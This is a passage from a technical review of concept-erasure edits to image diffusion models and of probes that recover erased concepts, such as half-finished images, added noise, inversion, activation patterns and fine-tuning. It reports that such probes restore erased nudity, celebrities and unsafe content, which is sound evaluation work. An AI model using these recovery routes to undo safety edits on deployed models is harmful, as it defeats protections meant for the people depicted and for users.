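Lu and colleagues also had the original model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model run the rest. The image is still mostly noise after 5 steps, but when the UCE-edited model took over at that point, the target was recognisable in 42.7 percent of the finished images, ten times the rate with a plain prompt. When it took over after 10 steps, the rate was 62.1 percent.

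STEREO's score rose the most in relative terms, from 3.2 percent after 5 steps to 21.2 percent after 10. The gradient ascent model scored about the same as STEREO after 5 steps, but only 3.2 percent after 10.

A half-finished image already has a layout from the original model. The early steps place the large shapes, and if those suggest a tower above a long roof, a model that can generate buildings has a good chance of finishing the image as a church. For every edit, more recognisable targets appeared when the original model had run for 10 steps than when it had run for 5.

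The head start doesn't explain everything, since all seven models received the same kind and completed the images very differently. The differences show how strongly each model's later steps move the image away from the target. A model might do this because it can no longer generate churches, or because it still detects one forming and steers away from it, which ESD's training loss rewards. A low completion rate therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge.

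### Adding noise during generation

In the noise probe, Lu and colleagues disturb the image with fresh random noise every time the model has removed some. If $D(z_t)$ is the result of an ordinary denoising step, generation continues from

$$z_{t-1} = D(z_t) + \eta\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\eta$ sets its strength. The idea is that an edit may have shifted the path that generation normally takes, while images of the target remain likely elsewhere. Random disturbances let the process wander off the usual path and perhaps reach them. In some examples, the probe brought back a church after both the learned embedding and the adversarial prompt had failed.

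This probe needs no example pictures or gradients, so it supplies information about the target only through the selection at the end. Lu and colleagues generated 24 images for each prompt, with different amounts of noise, and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the target. Choosing one of 24 images conveys at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits, far less than an embedding of 768 numbers can convey.

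But selection raises the rate even if the noise does nothing. If a model draws the target with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 24 is

$$1 - (1-p)^{24}.$$

ESD-u drew the target in 1.0 percent of images from plain prompts. For $p = 0.01$, the formula predicts 21 percent over 24 attempts, and the rate observed with the probe was 27.7 percent, so most of the apparent recovery could come from the number of attempts. For UCE, the formula predicts 66 percent, far more than the 21.9 percent observed, so either the attempts aren't independent or the added noise spoils many images. The formula can only suggest that repeated attempts inflate the result. To test this, the probe should be compared with the best of 24 ordinary images from the same edited model, also chosen by CLIP.

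Lu and colleagues do compare the probe with two ordinary samplers that add a standard amount of noise, which gives the following accuracies.

| Sampler | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM with standard noise | 13.8% | 20.6% | 18.3% |
| DDPM | 13.0% | 20.4% | 16.9% |
| Noise probe | 27.7% | 30.7% | 21.9% |

By contrast, the sampler that adds no noise produced the target close to 0 percent of the time. If the figures for the ordinary samplers come from single images, someone who switched to another common sampler would see the erased object in 13 to 21 percent of images without any search, which is the most worrying result in the study. A test of a diffusion model should at least repeat the plain prompts with each sampler that people are likely to use.

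The study also includes a proof sketch that added noise can recover an erased concept with a probability above zero. The proof assumes that the edited model still produces a weak signal of the concept in some intermediate images, so it explains how noise could reveal a trace but doesn't establish that a trace exists.

The published version of the study adds a probe in which a small classifier steers generation. Lu and colleagues train the classifier to recognise the target in noisy images, and at each generation step they move the image in the direction that raises the classifier's score. They report that this uncovers traces even in models that had withstood other probes. But the classifier has learned what the target looks like, and its guidance adds this information at every step, so the result should be treated with the same caution as one obtained with a learned embedding.

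### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

Lu and colleagues use these results to compare their two conceptual models of erasure. Avoidance changes the bracketed term in the guidance formula, so that the word "church" no longer pulls the image toward churches. Destruction leaves that pull in place but changes which images are likely under the model. In the published version, Lu and colleagues define destruction as reducing the concept's unconditional likelihood, the probability that the model produces it without a prompt.

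The two mechanisms should produce different replacement images. After avoidance, the name has little influence, so the replacements should be varied, like images made without a prompt. After destruction, the name still guides generation toward the missing concept, so the model should produce the closest thing it still can. To test this, Lu and colleagues applied edits of increasing strength and measured the average distance in CLIP's feature space between the resulting images and the original model's images of the target. They used 25 images per concept.

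With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily away from the target and tended to settle on one consistent replacement. With both versions of ESD, the images were more varied, and they changed abruptly at first but little as the edit grew stronger. The CLIP scores for plain prompts also fit this pattern: images from gradient ascent and task vectors scored 24.3 and 23.1 for similarity to the target's name, higher than those from any other edit, although the classifier rarely recognised the target in them. These images may have shown something close to the target, or a badly drawn version of it.

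Several edits don't fit neatly into either group:

- Task vectors resisted learned embeddings and half-finished images, like a destructive edit, but still restored much of the target in inpainting.
- STEREO also resisted embeddings, yet its rate rose sharply when the original model had done 10 of the steps. Its plain-prompt images had the lowest similarity to the target's name, 19.6, which looks more like avoidance.
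- RECE held up fairly well against adversarial prompts but gave way to embeddings and half-finished images.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The case is strong for UCE, because its edit changes only the matrices that bring in the prompt and does not alter the drawing layers. The case that gradient ascent destroys the concept is weaker, because it rests mainly on failed probes and consistent replacements, and broad damage to the model could produce both. Lu and colleagues also note that an edit based on avoidance can sometimes yield consistent replacements.

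Lu and colleagues' definition of destruction suggests a more direct test. An experimenter could add noise to real photographs of churches, have the model predict that noise without a prompt, and compare the errors before and after the edit. If the edited model assigns a lower probability to churches, its errors on them should be larger. That increase would be good evidence of destruction if it were limited to churches, but if errors on photographs of bridges and houses grew just as much, the edit damaged the model generally.

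### Inverting a picture of the target

Another probe begins with a finished picture and works backwards to starting noise from which the edited model will generate it. Without added noise, each generation step has the form

$$z_{t-1} = a_t z_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c),$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are known constants. Solving for the noisier image gives

$$z_t = \frac{z_{t-1} - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)}{a_t}.$$

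The unknown $z_t$ is on both sides of the equation, so the basic method uses the model's prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead. More accurate methods refine the estimate of $z_t$ at each step. Repeating the step until the picture has turned into noise gives its inverted latent.

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) did this with models edited by nine methods. They checked whether the model could rebuild the picture and whether the inverted latent looked like the random noise from which a model normally starts. For the second check, they measured the latents' distance from typical noise and divided it by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A high ratio means the model needs unusually improbable noise to draw the target, which they would expect after a successful edit. The table compares the original model with the range across seven edits.

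| Target | Detected in rebuilt images, original | Detected, edited | Distance ratio, original | Distance ratio, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 96% | 96% | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Parachute | 96% | 94–98% | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Garbage truck | 82% | 80–86% | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 |
| Tench (a fish) | 78% | 76–78% | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |

The edited models rebuilt the pictures as accurately as the original model did, starting from noise that was about as probable. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the edits did not erase the concepts. They also started the search from unrelated pictures and found at least ten well-separated latents for each target picture they tried. They therefore suggest that erasing a concept completely may be intractable.

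The results could also be nearly identical because the probe is insensitive to what a model has learned. The picture of a church enters the model as a grid of $4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ numbers, and the inverted latent has exactly as many, so it has room for the whole picture.

Even a network that has learned nothing and always predicts zero noise can perfectly reproduce a picture of a church, or of anything else. Inversion divides the picture by $a_t$ at every step, and generation multiplies it by $a_t$ again.

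Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, found the same problem in practice. They inverted pictures without a prompt, using optimisation to make the inversion accurate. When they put no limits on the optimisation, even a diffusion model with random weights could rebuild the target. A successful reconstruction alone is therefore not evidence that a model has retained knowledge.

Their remedy uses the size of the latent. When a diffusion model is trained, a noisy image is a mixture $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls toward zero as noise is added. Its expected squared length is

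$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2 = \bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,n,$$

with $n = 16{,}384$. The network that predicts zero violates this badly. Its latent is just a shrunken picture of squared length $\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2$, with the noise term missing. Xiang and colleagues penalise latents that fall far below the expected length, and report that this suppresses the false reconstructions while still recovering targets from models edited by twelve methods.

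This is an improvement, but it rules out only one kind of false positive, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about any picture. The more important comparison is with a model that has learned to draw walls, windows and roofs but has never learned churches. It could probably rebuild a church from a latent of the correct length, since it can draw all the parts and the latent specifies where they go.

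Rusanovsky and colleagues' check on probability has a similar limit. For standard random noise, the negative log-likelihood of a latent is

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2,$$

which depends only on its length. A latent could contain a detailed plan of a church and still count as typical noise if its length were right.

The researchers tried to show that inversion has limits by cutting a picture of a church into small patches and shuffling them. The edited model rebuilt the scrambled picture less accurately, and from less probable noise, with a negative log-likelihood of about 23,890 compared with 23,050 for the intact church. Random noise averages about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 90, so the scrambled picture's latent was clearly abnormal. The probe can therefore distinguish natural pictures from unnatural ones. But the model had never needed to learn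 to generate scrambled churches, and when the researchers put the patches back in order, the picture's CLIP similarity to "church" had dropped by only 10 percent, although a separate church detector no longer recognised it.

Weng and colleagues' results also suggest that inversion largely measures something other than a model's knowledge of the target. They inverted pictures on either the edited or the original model, then always generated new images from the edited one. The figures are again the percentage of images that contained the target.

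| Edit | Inverted on the edited model, no prompt | Inverted on the edited model, target named | Inverted on the original, no prompt | Inverted on the original, target named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 39.5 |
| UCE | 94.9 | 91.2 | 95.2 | 34.7 |
| Receler | 94.4 | 59.7 | 79.0 | 28.0 |

If the same network does both the inversion and the generation without a prompt, the target nearly always returns, even after Receler, which had resisted adversarial prompts. We would expect this if generation mostly reverses the inversion. When the original model supplies the latent, the result depends on the edit. UCE hardly changes what the model does without a prompt, so the edited model follows almost the same path as the original and produces the same picture. ESD changes more of that behaviour, and the picture comes back less often. Weng and colleagues read their results as evidence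 that the edits disrupt the link between text and image instead of fully erasing the concept, but their own statement that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information" weakens that reading.

### Separating supplied from retained knowledge

The most informative control would be to run the same probe on a reference model. Let $r_O$, $r_E$ and $r_R$ be the target rates that a probe reaches in the original, edited and reference models. A rough index of how much the edit left behind is

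$$\frac{r_E - r_R}{r_O - r_R}.$$

Suppose a learned embedding produces churches in 90 percent of the original model's images and 71 percent of the edited model's. If it produces them in 60 percent of the reference model's images, the index is 0.37, and most of the recovery in the edited model would have happened even if no trace remained. If the reference model reaches only 10 percent, the index is 0.76. The published rate of 71.2 percent for UCE is compatible with either case. When the original and reference rates, $r_O$ and $r_R$, are close together, as they might be for image inversion, the probe can't measure traces.

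Nobody is likely to retrain Stable Diffusion for each object someone wants to remove. But researchers could train small diffusion models on a few dozen kinds of object, leaving out a different kind each time, and use them to find which probes produce false positives. They would then know, at least roughly, which probes to trust on large models.

Another control, which needs no retraining, uses a newly made object that appears in no training data, such as an unusual clay figure. An experimenter could photograph it and run the probe on the edited model with those pictures. If the probe recovers the clay figure as readily as the erased church, recovering the church is weak evidence of a trace. The comparison is imperfect because a church is more complicated than a clay figure and shares more with other things the model can draw. Testing several invented objects of varying difficulty would help.

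Varying how much the input supplies would also help. Lu and colleagues did this on a small scale by using half-finished images with either 5 or 10 steps. An experimenter could extend the series down to a single step, hide increasing amounts of a picture before inpainting, or take embeddings from earlier in the search. A model that has kept the concept should be able to complete it from less input than a reference model, and the gap between the two models' curves would measure the difference.

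Finally, an experimenter should run a control with the wrong concept. If a half-finished image of a lighthouse, combined with the prompt "church", also produces churches, then starting from a half-finished church was not what made the model produce them. Shi and colleagues include a similar control when they test a model's internal activations, substituting a pattern from another concept with the same strength as the real one.

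## Testing the edited model's activations and how quickly it relearns

Testing with prompts, latents or partial images requires an input that gets past the edit. An experimenter who has the weights can instead change the network's activations, or train it a little further and see whether the feature returns. Like a learned embedding, either test can itself introduce the feature, so controls are just as important here.

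### What a one-layer edit leaves in place

The rank-one watermark edit left the church generator's later layers unchanged. In the linear case, the edited layer's output for a key $k$ is its original output $W_0k$ plus one added term:

$$W_1k = W_0k + \Lambda\,d^Tk.$$

If we subtract that term while the model runs, the later layers receive exactly the activations they received before the edit, and the watermark returns. An edit to one layer can only stop the activations that lead later layers to draw a feature, so those layers keep their ability to draw it.

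This experiment would teach us little because it only undoes the edit. A better test would start from a latent code whose image never had a watermark and add a fixed multiple of $-\Lambda$ to the edited layer's output along the bottom of the grid. This vector points from the replacement background toward the old response to text. If letters appeared, a single vector would be enough to make the later layers draw text, much as turning on door units made doors appear. If only a smear appeared, the later layers probably need a pattern that varies from place to place. Nobody appears to have published either experiment on the church generator. Bau and colleagues counted watermarks in finished images and did not put the old activations back.

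The argument also applies to edits that change several layers and leave the rest unchanged. In the models that Shi and colleagues tested, UCE had changed 32 matrices, all in cross-attention. Supplying the original outputs of those matrices would turn the edited model back into the original. ESD-u had changed 218 modules outside cross-attention, including the self-attention and residual layers that help draw objects. Restoring the activations at a few places might not bring an object back after an edit like this, so the experiment is worth running for these edits.

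At every denoising step, Shi and colleagues also ran the original U-Net on the edited model's half-finished image and copied the outputs of three blocks of layers into the edited model. This brought back cats in 92 percent of images after UCE and 89 percent after ESD-x. It brought back nudity in 47 percent of images after ESD-x but in none after ESD-u.

Van Gogh's style did not return after ESD-x either. ESD-x changes only cross-attention, so copying the outputs of every changed layer would necessarily have restored the style. This result therefore shows only that copying from those three blocks was not enough to restore it.

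Copying activations also gives the edited model information from the original model at every step, specific to the image being generated. The same researchers' main experiment, SAE-Audit, gives the edited model much less information from the original.

### How SAE-Audit works

SAE-Audit adds one fixed pattern to the activations of each of three blocks, without changing the prompt or the weights, and checks whether the erased concept reappears.

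The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with "dog". Each concept has five kinds of scene, with four pairs per kind and ten seeds per pair, which makes 200 combinations. The researchers keep a combination only if the original model draws a cat for the cat prompt but not for the dog prompt, and the edited model fails to draw the cat. They use three kinds of scene to build the pattern, one to choose its strength, and one for the final test. The final test therefore uses new scenes but reuses the same seeds.

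**2. Choose the blocks.** The U-Net has 38 blocks where a program can read and change activations. The researchers pick the three blocks whose activations in the original model respond most to the target. They rank the blocks by comparing the average response either with its variation between images or with the overall size of the activations, and they run the whole test once with each ranking.

**3. Train a sparse autoencoder on each block.** A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection. If $h$ is the activation vector at one image location, after rescaling, the autoencoder computes

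$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d,$$

and training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest entries of $z$, here 32. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its pattern. For a block with 1,280 channels there are 5,120 features. A single channel often responds to several things at once, and the hope is that a feature responds to only one. The autoencoders learn from the original model's activations alone, and both models' activations are then expressed in the same features.

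**4. Find the features that the edit weakened.** For each feature, let $\mu_N$ be the average difference between the target prompts and the contrast prompts in the original model, $s$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $\mu_E$ the average difference in the edited model. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the feature's score is

$$V = \frac{|\mu_N|}{s}\,(1 - R), \qquad R = \frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N} \text{ limited to the range 0 to 1.}$$

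Suppose a feature differs by 2 on average in the original model, with a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.5 in the edited model. Then $R = 0.25$ and $V = 1.5$. If the edit had left the difference at 2, the score would be zero. The ten highest-scoring features in each block form the pattern.

**5. Add the lost response back.** Let $\pi$ hold the original differences $\mu_N$ for the ten chosen features and zeros everywhere else. While the edited model generates an image, a program replaces each activation vector $h$ with

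$$h' = h + \alpha\,W_d\,\pi,$$

apart from a rescaling of the channels. The addition is the same at every location, in every step and for every prompt. The strength $\alpha$ is whichever of seven values gives the highest detector scores on the validation scenes.

As a control, the researchers assign the same values to randomly chosen features and add that pattern at the same strength. They count a concept as recovered if the real pattern beats the random one by at least 20 percentage points and the difference is statistically significant.

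*Concept Acupuncturist* uses sparse autoencoders to make edits and introduces two scores for comparing a model's features before and after an edit. Such a comparison can show that a feature has weakened, but testing whether the later layers would still respond to it requires adding the feature back, as SAE-Audit does.

### Recovery compared with random patterns

The table shows results for seven of the 13 concepts that Shi and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first number in each cell is the percentage of test images in which a detector found the target after the real pattern was added, and the second is the percentage after the random one. SDErasure is a newer method that changed only cross-attention layers in this experiment.

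| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 74 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 62 / 0 | 81 / 6 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 81 / 44 |
| Truck | 100 | 96 / 4 | 79 / 8 | 62 / 0 | 34 / 0 | 80 / 5 |
| Nudity | 91 | 71 / 6 | 48 / 0 | 59 / 5 | 77 / 0 | not tested |
| Spider-Man | 100 | 24 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 33 / 5 |
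| Seurat's style | 84 | 94 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 81 / 14 |
| Monet's style | 47 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Each cell shows the better of the two block rankings, which makes the table look more favourable than either ranking alone would. For example, bicycles after UCE returned in 100 percent of images with one ranking and 24 percent with the other. The researchers preferred results that kept the rest of the scene, so the better result isn't always the one with the higher rate. Of the 67 combinations of concept and method they could test, one ranking recovered the concept in 22, the other in 37, and at least one succeeded in 40. Those 40 include 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted characters or logos.

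The random control shows how much of a result comes from merely disturbing the network, which is usually almost none. The exception is bicycles after SDErasure, which the random pattern restored in 44 percent of images. The edited model's images already scored 0.40 on average, and the threshold for counting as a bicycle was 0.6, so a small change in almost any direction could raise an image above it. The sample was also small, with the tested pattern restoring bicycles in 13 of 16 images and the random pattern in 7.

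The results fit the argument about unchanged layers. Of the same 13 concepts, the two rankings recovered 4 and 9 after UCE, which doesn't change the drawing layers, but 0 and 5 after ESD-u, which does. A recovery after UCE mostly confirms that the test works, since we already knew those layers were intact. The five recoveries after ESD-u are more informative, because that edit could have destroyed the model's ability to draw the concept.

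It is uncertain how well these numbers would hold up. Shi and colleagues call the results exploratory because they had seen some test results before settling parts of the method. They later rebuilt the cat experiment for UCE from public weights, fixed every setting in advance and used six new kinds of scene. The pattern produced a cat in 7 of 48 images, and the random control produced none. If both patterns were equally effective, such a split would occur less than 2 percent of the time, so the effect is probably real. But the new success rate is 15 percent, far below the earlier 76 percent. Part of the drop comes from keeping every image this time, including those where the original model also failed. The detector found a cat in only 21 of the original model's 48 images, three times as many as with the pattern.

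A small trial on the newer model FLUX was inconclusive. After an edit with double projections aimed at English springers, the pattern restored the dogs in 11 of 48 images, and the random control restored them in 8.

### Bicycles made of texture

A detector can count an image as a recovery even if the image doesn't show the requested scene. The bicycle prompts also asked for a person. With the ranking that reached 100 percent, repeated bicycle frames filled the picture, and a detector found a person in only 1 percent of the images. The original and edited models both drew the person at least 99 percent of the time. The later layers evidently still draw tubes and wheels when activated, but this falls well short of drawing a person on a bicycle.

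The result for Seurat's style has a similar problem. The detector chose among 40 named artists and five generic labels. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting", the recovery rate after ESD-x fell from 94 to 19 percent, while the original model's rate fell only from 88 to 75 percent. The pattern had brought back dots of colour more than Seurat's way of composing a picture.

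Images that fell short of the detector's threshold often contained parts of the removed subject. Some showed cat fur filling the frame, or an eye and a nose at the edge. One showed Spider-Man's gloved hand on a grey suit, and another showed Pikachu's ears on the white animal that the edited model draws in Pikachu's place. Whole cats also appeared sometimes, which is perhaps surprising because adding the same vector everywhere gives the network no information about where anything belongs.

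Three people rated a sample of images from the cat experiment. They found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images made with the pattern, compared with 1 of 20 made with the random control.

### What the added pattern supplies

The values in the pattern come from the original model, so a recovery doesn't prove that the edited model had kept the concept. The random control can't settle this, because a random pattern contains no information about cats.

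Shi and colleagues applied an early version of the cat pattern for ESD-x while prompting for dogs. The detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, up from 2 without the pattern, and dogs appeared in only 20, down from 32. The pattern can therefore add a cat when the prompt doesn't mention one. With truck prompts, only 5 of 40 images contained cats. Both the cat pattern and the random one damaged the trucks, so part of the side effect comes simply from making a large change to the activations.

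Still, the pattern supplies much less information than an inverted picture, because it consists of only 30 feature values with no layout. If the edited model places two ears, a nose and whiskers correctly on a city sidewalk, the arrangement must come from its own layers. We don't know how specific that ability is to cats. A network that can draw dogs and foxes might need only a hint of cat fur to produce a passable cat. For UCE, we can rule this out as the whole explanation because the layers that drew cats in the original model are unchanged, but we can't rule it out for ESD-u.

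A reference model would help less here than with other probes, because separately trained networks arrange their activations differently, and a cat pattern from one would not represent cats in another. The experimenter could instead train a network on images without cats, copy it, and teach the copy to generate cats while changing it as little as possible. They could then build a cat pattern from the copy and add it to the original network's activations. If the original generated cats, the pattern would be enough to produce them even in a network that had never been trained on cats.

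A failure to recover a style is no easier to interpret. SAE-Audit did not recover Monet's style after any of the six edits, with either ranking. But when the researchers skipped the autoencoder and added the average difference between the two sets of activations, a detector found Monet's style in 88 percent of images after ESD-u. So the zeros in the table result from the chosen pattern, not from a loss of Monet's style from the weights. The 88 percent figure also needs caution, because the original model reaches only 47 percent when the prompt names Monet. The images produced after ESD-u had Monet's brushwork but not the requested composition, and the detector seems to give high scores to exaggerated brushwork.

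Another comparison suggests that the edits work roughly as intended. Shi and colleagues also built patterns from features that respond to the concept but that the edit had not weakened. With the first block ranking, these restored the target in 4 percent of images on average, compared with 22 percent for the weakened features. Strengthening the surviving features adds little because the edited model already has them, whereas it lacks the part of the response that the edit suppressed.

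### Retraining on the erased concept

Fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even when copying activations does not. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned five edited models for 200 steps each, using the original model as a guide, and the erased concept returned in 61 to 100 percent of images. In the two cases where copying activations had recovered nothing, fine-tuning brought back nudity in 76 percent of images after ESD-u and Van Gogh's style in 100 percent after ESD-x. But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. The original model produced Van Gogh's style in only 62 percent of images on the same prompts, so the retrained model had learned to produce it more reliably than the original.

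In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used retraining as their main test. They removed ten objects and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then fine-tuned the edited models in two ways.

The first was DreamBooth, a standard technique for teaching a model a new subject, such as a particular dog, from a few pictures. It trains the model to predict the noise in pictures of the target when the prompt contains a rare made-up word. A second loss term trains the model on general pictures of the same category so that it can still generate them. Liu and Zhang trained for 500 steps.

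The second method reverses ESD and needs no pictures. For the prompt $c$, "a photo of a church", and a more general prompt $c^*$, "a photo of a building", it trains the model to predict

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon(c^*) + \gamma\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon_{\text{none}}],$$

which strengthens the effect of the word "church". This took about 200 steps. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

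| Object | Original | After ESD | ESD, then reversed | ESD, then DreamBooth | After UCE | UCE, then reversed | UCE, then DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 77.0 | 4.8 | 74.5 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Chain saw | 77.3 | 0.0 | 78.3 | 54.3 | 0.0 | 43.0 | 98.5 |
| French horn | 99.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.5 | 2.5 | 99.3 | 81.0 |
| Golf ball | 93.3 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 33.8 | 68.5 | 90.5 | 15.0 |
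| Tench | 68.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 29.5 |
| Average of ten | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppress concepts without eliminating them. That may well be true, but these results are weak evidence for it because there was no comparison with a model that had never learned the concepts. People use DreamBooth to teach models things they have never seen. A model that had never learned chain saws might also draw them after 500 steps of training on pictures of chain saws. Ren and colleagues' Blank Canvas model similarly picked up painters' styles from a few examples.

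Two results in the table suggest that DreamBooth does more than recover old knowledge. Chain saws were recognisable in 98.5 percent of images after UCE and DreamBooth, compared with 77.3 percent for the original model, so the training must have taught the model something. Golf balls were still recognisable in 68.5 percent of images after the UCE edit, but DreamBooth training meant to restore them reduced this to 15 percent.

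Liu and Zhang don't make clear which model supplies the predictions in the target for the reversed ESD training. If the original model does, the edited model is being trained to copy a model that can still generate churches, so its success is little evidence of what it had kept. If the edited model supplies them, success would be much stronger evidence. But then we would expect the method to fail after a strong ESD edit, because ESD trains the bracketed term to point away from churches, and strengthening that term should push images further away. The return of French horns in 100 percent of images therefore suggests that either the original model supplied the predictions or the ESD edit was far from exact.

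The results for styles are hard to interpret. The original model's CLIP score for Caravaggio was 0.23. ESD lowered it to 0.10, and DreamBooth then raised it to 0.97. An image that matches its text well normally scores about 0.3, so 0.97 probably reflects something other than a faithful return of the style.

### Measuring how quickly a model relearns

Liu and Zhang report that relearning took less than seven minutes on one graphics card, averaging 245 seconds for DreamBooth and 369 for the reversed training. Retraining therefore takes little computing time, which matters to anyone who publishes edited weights. These timings don't show that the edited model relearns unusually fast, because each run had a fixed number of steps. They also timed the runs on cassette players, which the classifier recognised in only 6.8 percent of the original model's images.

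To measure speed, an experimenter would generate test images throughout the fine-tuning and record the number of steps needed to reach some target rate, say 50 percent. If the edited model needs $T_E$ steps and a reference model needs $T_R$, the share of training that the edited model saves is

$$1 - \frac{T_E}{T_R}.$$

Suppose the edited model relearns churches in 50 steps. If a reference model needs 200, the edited model needs 75 percent fewer steps, which would be good evidence of a trace. If the reference model needs 60, the edited model needs only 17 percent fewer, a difference that might have other causes. The pictures, learning rate and batch size have to be the same for both models.

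Without a reference model, the experimenter could train one copy of the edited model on churches and another on an invented object, such as the clay figure. The second copy would also show whether the edit had slowed learning in general, which could make the model seem free of traces even if some remained.

The choice of retraining pictures can also help distinguish what the model retained from what it learned during retraining. For example, an experimenter could remove churches from a model, then retrain it only on pictures of church exteriors. If the model starts generating pews and altars again, it can't have learned them from those pictures. The strictest test uses retraining pictures that don't show the target at all.

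### Concepts that return after training on other images

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that erased concepts often come back when the edited model is fine-tuned on other content, an effect they call concept resurgence. In one experiment, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the edited model on 250 generated images of ten other celebrities. In a second, they erased Iron Man and trained on other fictional characters. In a third, they erased cars, ships and birds and trained on things such as trout, roses and lobsters. In a fourth, they erased violence, hate, harassment and self-harm and trained with prompts that a classifier had rated harmless.

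Fine-tuning ran for 1,000 steps and in most cases changed only small matrices added to the model. For UCE it updated all the weights, because training only the added matrices had not restored any of the erased content. The table shows how often a detector found the erased content before and after fine-tuning. EraseDiff fine-tunes the model to forget one set of images while preserving another.

| Edit | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
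|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

The celebrity results are the best evidence of traces from any retraining experiment. A picture of Elizabeth Taylor contains no information about Andrew Garfield's face, and the detector had to give the right name, so the edited model must have kept nearly everything it needed to draw the erased people. A reference model would still be a useful check, because the CLIP text encoder was trained on captioned pictures and may pass on something about a person's appearance along with the name, though this alone seems unlikely to produce 95 percent.

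The evidence is weaker for the other tasks. For Iron Man, the experimenters generated 25 images for each of three rounds of testing, so a rise from zero to 10 percent amounts to a few pictures. ESD had removed less than half of the unsafe content to begin with.

After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to start bringing them back. ESD's edits became more fragile as it erased more concepts, but the other methods showed no such pattern. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that for less than 1 percent of 2,000 prompts, a fine-tuned model drew an erased object that the prompt hadn't named, such as a car when asked for an airplane.

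The practical risk here differs from that in the other tests because the erased celebrities could return without anyone trying to recover them. A company could download an edited model, train it on its own pictures and end up with the erased content without noticing.

The "unrelated" images were still fairly close to the target, however, because the training set for celebrities showed other celebrities and the one for characters showed other characters. ESD's edit may weaken the model's response to famous names in general, so that training on a few of them reverses a change they all share. We could test this by fine-tuning on landscapes instead. If the model still failed to generate the erased celebrities, the resurgence would depend on repairing damage to similar concepts. If it could generate them again, the edit would be fragile in a more general way.

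### A linear model of resurgence

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a very simple diffusion model, which predicts the noise in an image $z_t$ as $Wz_t$. They represent the erased concept as a set of directions in which $W$ produces no output, and show that fine-tuning changes $W$ in those directions whenever the new training examples overlap with them, even slightly. They conclude that some resurgence is inevitable.

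This shows that fine-tuning disturbs the edit, but not that the concept returns. Consider one direction by itself, and let $\lambda$ be the variance of the new training images along it. As in the formula for noisy images, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the original picture in the mixture. The weight that predicts the noise best is

$$w = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\bar\alpha_t\lambda + 1 - \bar\alpha_t}.$$

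If $y$ is the noisy image's component in that direction, subtracting the predicted noise leaves an estimate of the clean picture equal to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lambda}{\bar\alpha_t\lambda + 1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;y.$$

When the new images don't vary in the erased direction, $\lambda$ is zero and so is the estimate. Fine-tuning has changed the weight, but the model now removes everything in that direction as noise. When $\lambda$ is above zero, the content that appears depends only on the new images. This kind of linear model has only one best set of weights for a given collection of images, whatever it learned before, so it has no hidden knowledge that training could restore. Real networks evidently do, and explaining why training on one face brings back another will require a model with more than one layer.

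### Why UCE resists resurgence

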